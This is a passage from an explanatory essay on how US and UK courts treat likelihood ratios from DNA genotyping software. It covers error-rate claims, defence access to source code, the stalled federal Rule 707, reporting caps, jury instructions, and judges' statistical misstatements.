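- whether the DNA reached the gun through a handshake or something both roommates had touched.

Sutton thought the 7% might even help the defence on the last point, because a few cells can reach a gun without anyone holding it.

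### An error rate of one in 146 trillion

In March 2026, another federal appeals court approved TrueAllele in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026). Pennsylvania police had found a gun in a bag with Anderson's identity card. The state laboratory could not say whether his DNA was in the mixture on the gun. Cybergenetics ran TrueAllele on the laboratory's data and reported an LR of 11.5 trillion.

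The court heard two error rates for TrueAllele. One was 0.005%, from a 2014 study that the program's developer, Mark Perlin, carried out with Virginia's forensic laboratory. The other was about one in 146 trillion, which the government's expert estimated for this case from the size of the LR.

| Error rate | Ruling | Where it came from | Does it include sample swaps and contamination? |
|---|---|---|---|
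| About 1% | Gissantaner | Comparisons with 300,000 non-contributors | No |
| 0.005% | Anderson | A study of Virginia DNA mixtures | No |
| 1 in 146 trillion | Anderson | An estimate based on the LR | No |

Nobody could have measured the last rate, because an evaluator would have to test about 18,000 times as many non-contributors as there are people in the world to expect even one such error. The rate is about 13 times smaller than 1 in 11.5 trillion, so it fits the rule that a non-contributor has at most a 1/x chance of an LR of x or more. It is therefore another way of expressing what the LR implies about coincidence, and it depends on the same model. If the chance of a mistake that implicated Anderson was one in a million, the effective LR was about a million, however small the chance of a coincidence.

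Anderson's lawyers objected that the rates left out operators' mistakes and faults in the software's code. Bove called this little more than speculation, because the lawyers had not tied any such fault to the case. In their motion, they had not challenged the state laboratory's handling of the DNA, so the court had no reason to estimate how often such handling goes wrong.

Cybergenetics also ran programs from five other companies or groups on the same data, and all gave LRs similar to TrueAllele's. This is good evidence that another program would not have given a very different answer, but it can't rule out a mistake made before the data reached the programs.

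Bove rejected an unpublished 2024 ruling, *United States v. Russell*, in which another appeals court had criticized the admission of STRmix evidence. The trial judge in that case had held no hearing on reliability, and the appeals court relied on a draft of the review by Butler and colleagues. The draft said there were no established criteria for complex mixtures with little DNA. The final version dropped that statement but still said that too little public data exists for outsiders to assess the programs. Bove answered that judges consider peer review and general acceptance under Daubert, and that outside assessment has never been decisive. Perlin had helped write seven of the eight peer-reviewed studies of TrueAllele before the court.

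Both appeals courts treated cross-examination as the way to expose weaknesses in a particular result. But Anderson had pleaded guilty after the trial judge admitted the evidence, so no jury heard such a cross-examination. The experiments with mock jurors also give only mixed support for relying on cross-examination.

### Whether the defence may read the code

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division demanded closer scrutiny of TrueAllele. Two men had fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. TrueAllele linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask that police found along his escape route. Perlin testified for two days at a hearing on whether the program was reliable. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for TrueAllele's source code (the instructions its programmers had written), but the trial judge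 refused.

The appeals court reversed that decision. It held that a defendant who shows a "particularized need" can inspect the code, bug reports and design documents of novel genotyping software, under an order that protects the company's trade secrets. The judge weighs whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case.

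The court cited earlier code reviews that had found serious faults, including reviews of a breathalyser and of New York City's own genotyping program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. It also cited coding errors in STRmix. STRmix (2021) replied that the briefs in the case made some incorrect statements about its program.

Anderson also asked for TrueAllele's code. The trial judge refused, and in 2026 the federal appeals court upheld the refusal. The two appeals courts disagreed on what it takes to test a program.

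| | Pickett | Anderson |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Frye | Daubert |
| Whose acceptance counts | Computer scientists' as well | Forensic DNA specialists' |
| What the defence needs | The code, under a protective order | The algorithm, a log of changes and a chance to run the program |

Testing a program on known samples can reveal wrong answers, and comparing programs has exposed at least one coding error, in EuroForMix. But both methods could miss a fault that appears only with an unusual mixture, and someone reading the code might spot it. Since a protective order burdens the company little, the New Jersey court has the better argument on access. Faulty code is only part of the problem, though. In the federal drug case, changing the peak threshold altered STRmix's LR by a factor of about 14,000, which could have happened even if the program had no errors.

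New Jersey has since moved its criminal courts towards the Daubert factors, according to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing*. The state's Supreme Court told judges to reconsider previously approved methods when their scientific reliability has changed, and later ordered a full hearing on fingerprints. Courts there still admit software evidence. In the Superior Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro* (2025), a judge refused to exclude results from two versions of STRmix.

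### The federal rule that stalled

American rulemakers have also considered a new rule for machine-generated evidence. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards of Rule 702 to a machine's output when no expert presents it, for example when a police officer who simply ran a face recognition search reports the result. The proposal was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026.

Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) explains that the committee decided in May 2026 not to recommend proposed Rule 707 for now. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The committee redrafted the rule to cover artificial intelligence instead, with a presumption that an expert must explain how the system works, and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports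 that the parent committee sent the rule back for more study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says any version is more than three years away at the earliest, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project.

The delay matters little for genotyping software, because an expert normally presents the LR and Rule 702 already applies. The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin likewise thinks American evidence rules mostly work, and that the gap is in how they handle testimony from non-expert witnesses (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

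In the redraft, Furman suggests that when no expert can be cross-examined, judges consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. This advice could also help jurors in DNA cases where an expert does testify.

### Limits on the number and the words

Laboratories limit what a jury will hear even before a judge becomes involved. In 2022, Hicks and colleagues still described the British cap of one billion as current practice. The cap was adopted when there was little research on independence between loci. The Forensic Science Regulator has since issued new guidance for England and Wales on reporting the strength of DNA evidence, so laboratories there may have changed what they do.

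Capping the reported LR at one billion means jurors don't hear numbers in the octillions, but the capped number still doesn't reflect the risk of a laboratory mistake. It would do so only if the chance of a mistake were about one in a billion, which is far lower than anyone has shown. A cap also gives a clean sample with an LR of an octillion the same reported number as a mixture whose LR is actually a billion.

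American laboratories can choose their own caps. SWGDAM also gives a rule for laboratories that calculate an LR for several population groups and report only one. If the LRs are 4, 1 and 0.1, they should report 0.1. Reporting 1, the neutral value, would hide a result that favours the defendant.

SWGDAM wants the whole verbal scale printed in the report. In the UK, the police's Forensic Capability Network (FCN, 2026) includes a scale of support in its notes and asks people writing short forensic reports to cite the relevant section. If the report doesn't reproduce the scale, a reader sees only the phrase. In a 2014 experiment by Martire and colleagues, people misread weak evidence most often when they saw the phrase alone.

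Sutton suggests that a judge who fears jurors will misunderstand an LR could also use Rule 403, which guards against misleading evidence, to make the lawyers describe it differently. The opinion does not give any alternative wording.

In *R v Doheny and Adams* (1996), England's Court of Appeal offered a sample instruction in which the judge tells jurors that the DNA could have come from perhaps four or five men in the United Kingdom, that the defendant is one of them, and that they must decide on all the evidence whether he left the stain. This avoids the prosecutor's fallacy because it makes clear that the DNA alone leaves several candidates.

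The instruction works less well for modern results. With a random match probability of one in a billion, the expected number of other matching people in a country of 70 million is 0.07. Jurors who are told that practically nobody else could match may conclude that the DNA evidence settles the case, even though a laboratory mistake or innocent transfer remains possible.

There is also little evidence that instructions change how jurors use an LR. In the fingerprint case that Garrett and colleagues tested, including error rates in the judge's instructions did not reduce guilty votes when the expert had given an LR.

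### Whether a ratio conflicts with the presumption of innocence

Some critics would keep LRs out of criminal trials. They argue that an LR seems to answer the jury's question, because it compares the prosecution's account with a defence account that the laboratory made up. They say this takes over the jury's role and undermines the presumption of innocence and the prosecution's duty to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

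In *Algorithms on Trial* (2025), Sallavaci replies that the criticism misunderstands what forensic evidence can do, how experts reach their opinions and what the presumption means. A properly stated LR does leave the jury's question open. Gissantaner's LR of 49 million measures how much more probable the DNA findings are if he contributed than if he did not. It does not show whether he held the gun, and the prosecution must still prove that he did.

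The best reply is that the ratio may use the wrong alternative. A defendant doesn't have to offer any explanation, so the laboratory usually compares him with an unknown, unrelated person. Suppose his defense would be that the DNA is his brother's. In the earlier example with twenty loci, the LR was 10^34 against a stranger but 2 × 10^10 against a full brother. The law hasn't shifted the burden of proof, but in practice, unless the defendant or an expert he finds brings up the brother, the jury will hear the wrong comparison.

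The reply is stronger if jurors read the LR as the odds that the DNA is the defendant's. They are then assuming even odds before they hear any DNA evidence, which is hard to reconcile with presuming him innocent. This is a reason to explain the LR and to calculate it against more than one alternative, but not to ban it, since jurors who heard only that the defendant "matched" would have even less information.

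### Judges make the same mistakes

Sutton states the LR correctly and warns that it does not show how likely Gissantaner was to have possessed the gun. But the same opinion says the software helps measure the probability that a mixture includes someone's DNA, which is the prosecutor's fallacy. It also equates a low LR with low "confidence" that the person was included.

According to another sentence, it would be "unusual", without considering any other evidence, if the mixture contained none of Gissantaner's DNA. Suppose we take that literally and start by treating him as no more likely to be the contributor than any of the world's eight billion people. An LR of 49 million then gives odds of about 1 to 163 that the DNA is his, so it probably isn't. The sentence is reasonable only because of other evidence, namely that he lived in the house where the gun was.

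Bove quotes that sentence approvingly in Anderson's case. There it happens to be safer, because an LR of 11.5 trillion would turn the same starting odds into about 1,400 to 1. Bove also writes that a "positive" LR supports the proposition that the defendant contributed. An LR of 0.1 is positive too, and it supports the opposite. (The statement would be true of the LR's logarithm, which is negative when the LR is below 1.)

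The New Jersey Appellate Division, the most sceptical of the three courts about the software, defines the LR as the probability that one person was a contributor compared with the probability that an unrelated person was, but this describes the posterior odds. All these judges had written arguments, a record of expert testimony, and time to revise their wording.

England's Court of Appeal made a different mistake in *R v T* (2010), a murder case. A footwear expert had told the jury that there was moderate scientific support for the view that the defendant's trainers had left marks at the scene. Jurors did not know that the phrase was based on an LR of about 100. The court quashed the conviction and ruled that footwear experts should not use LRs even to form their opinions, because the data on the frequency of different shoes were too uncertain. It accepted LRs for DNA, and possibly for other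 fields with firm statistics.

The court had good reason to object to a hidden calculation based on doubtful data. But it largely equated using an LR with applying Bayes' theorem, which also requires prior odds, and the expert had not supplied any. It also still allowed footwear experts to give opinions from experience. Such an expert must still judge how probable the marks would be if another shoe had made them, and that judgement is harder to challenge without a number.
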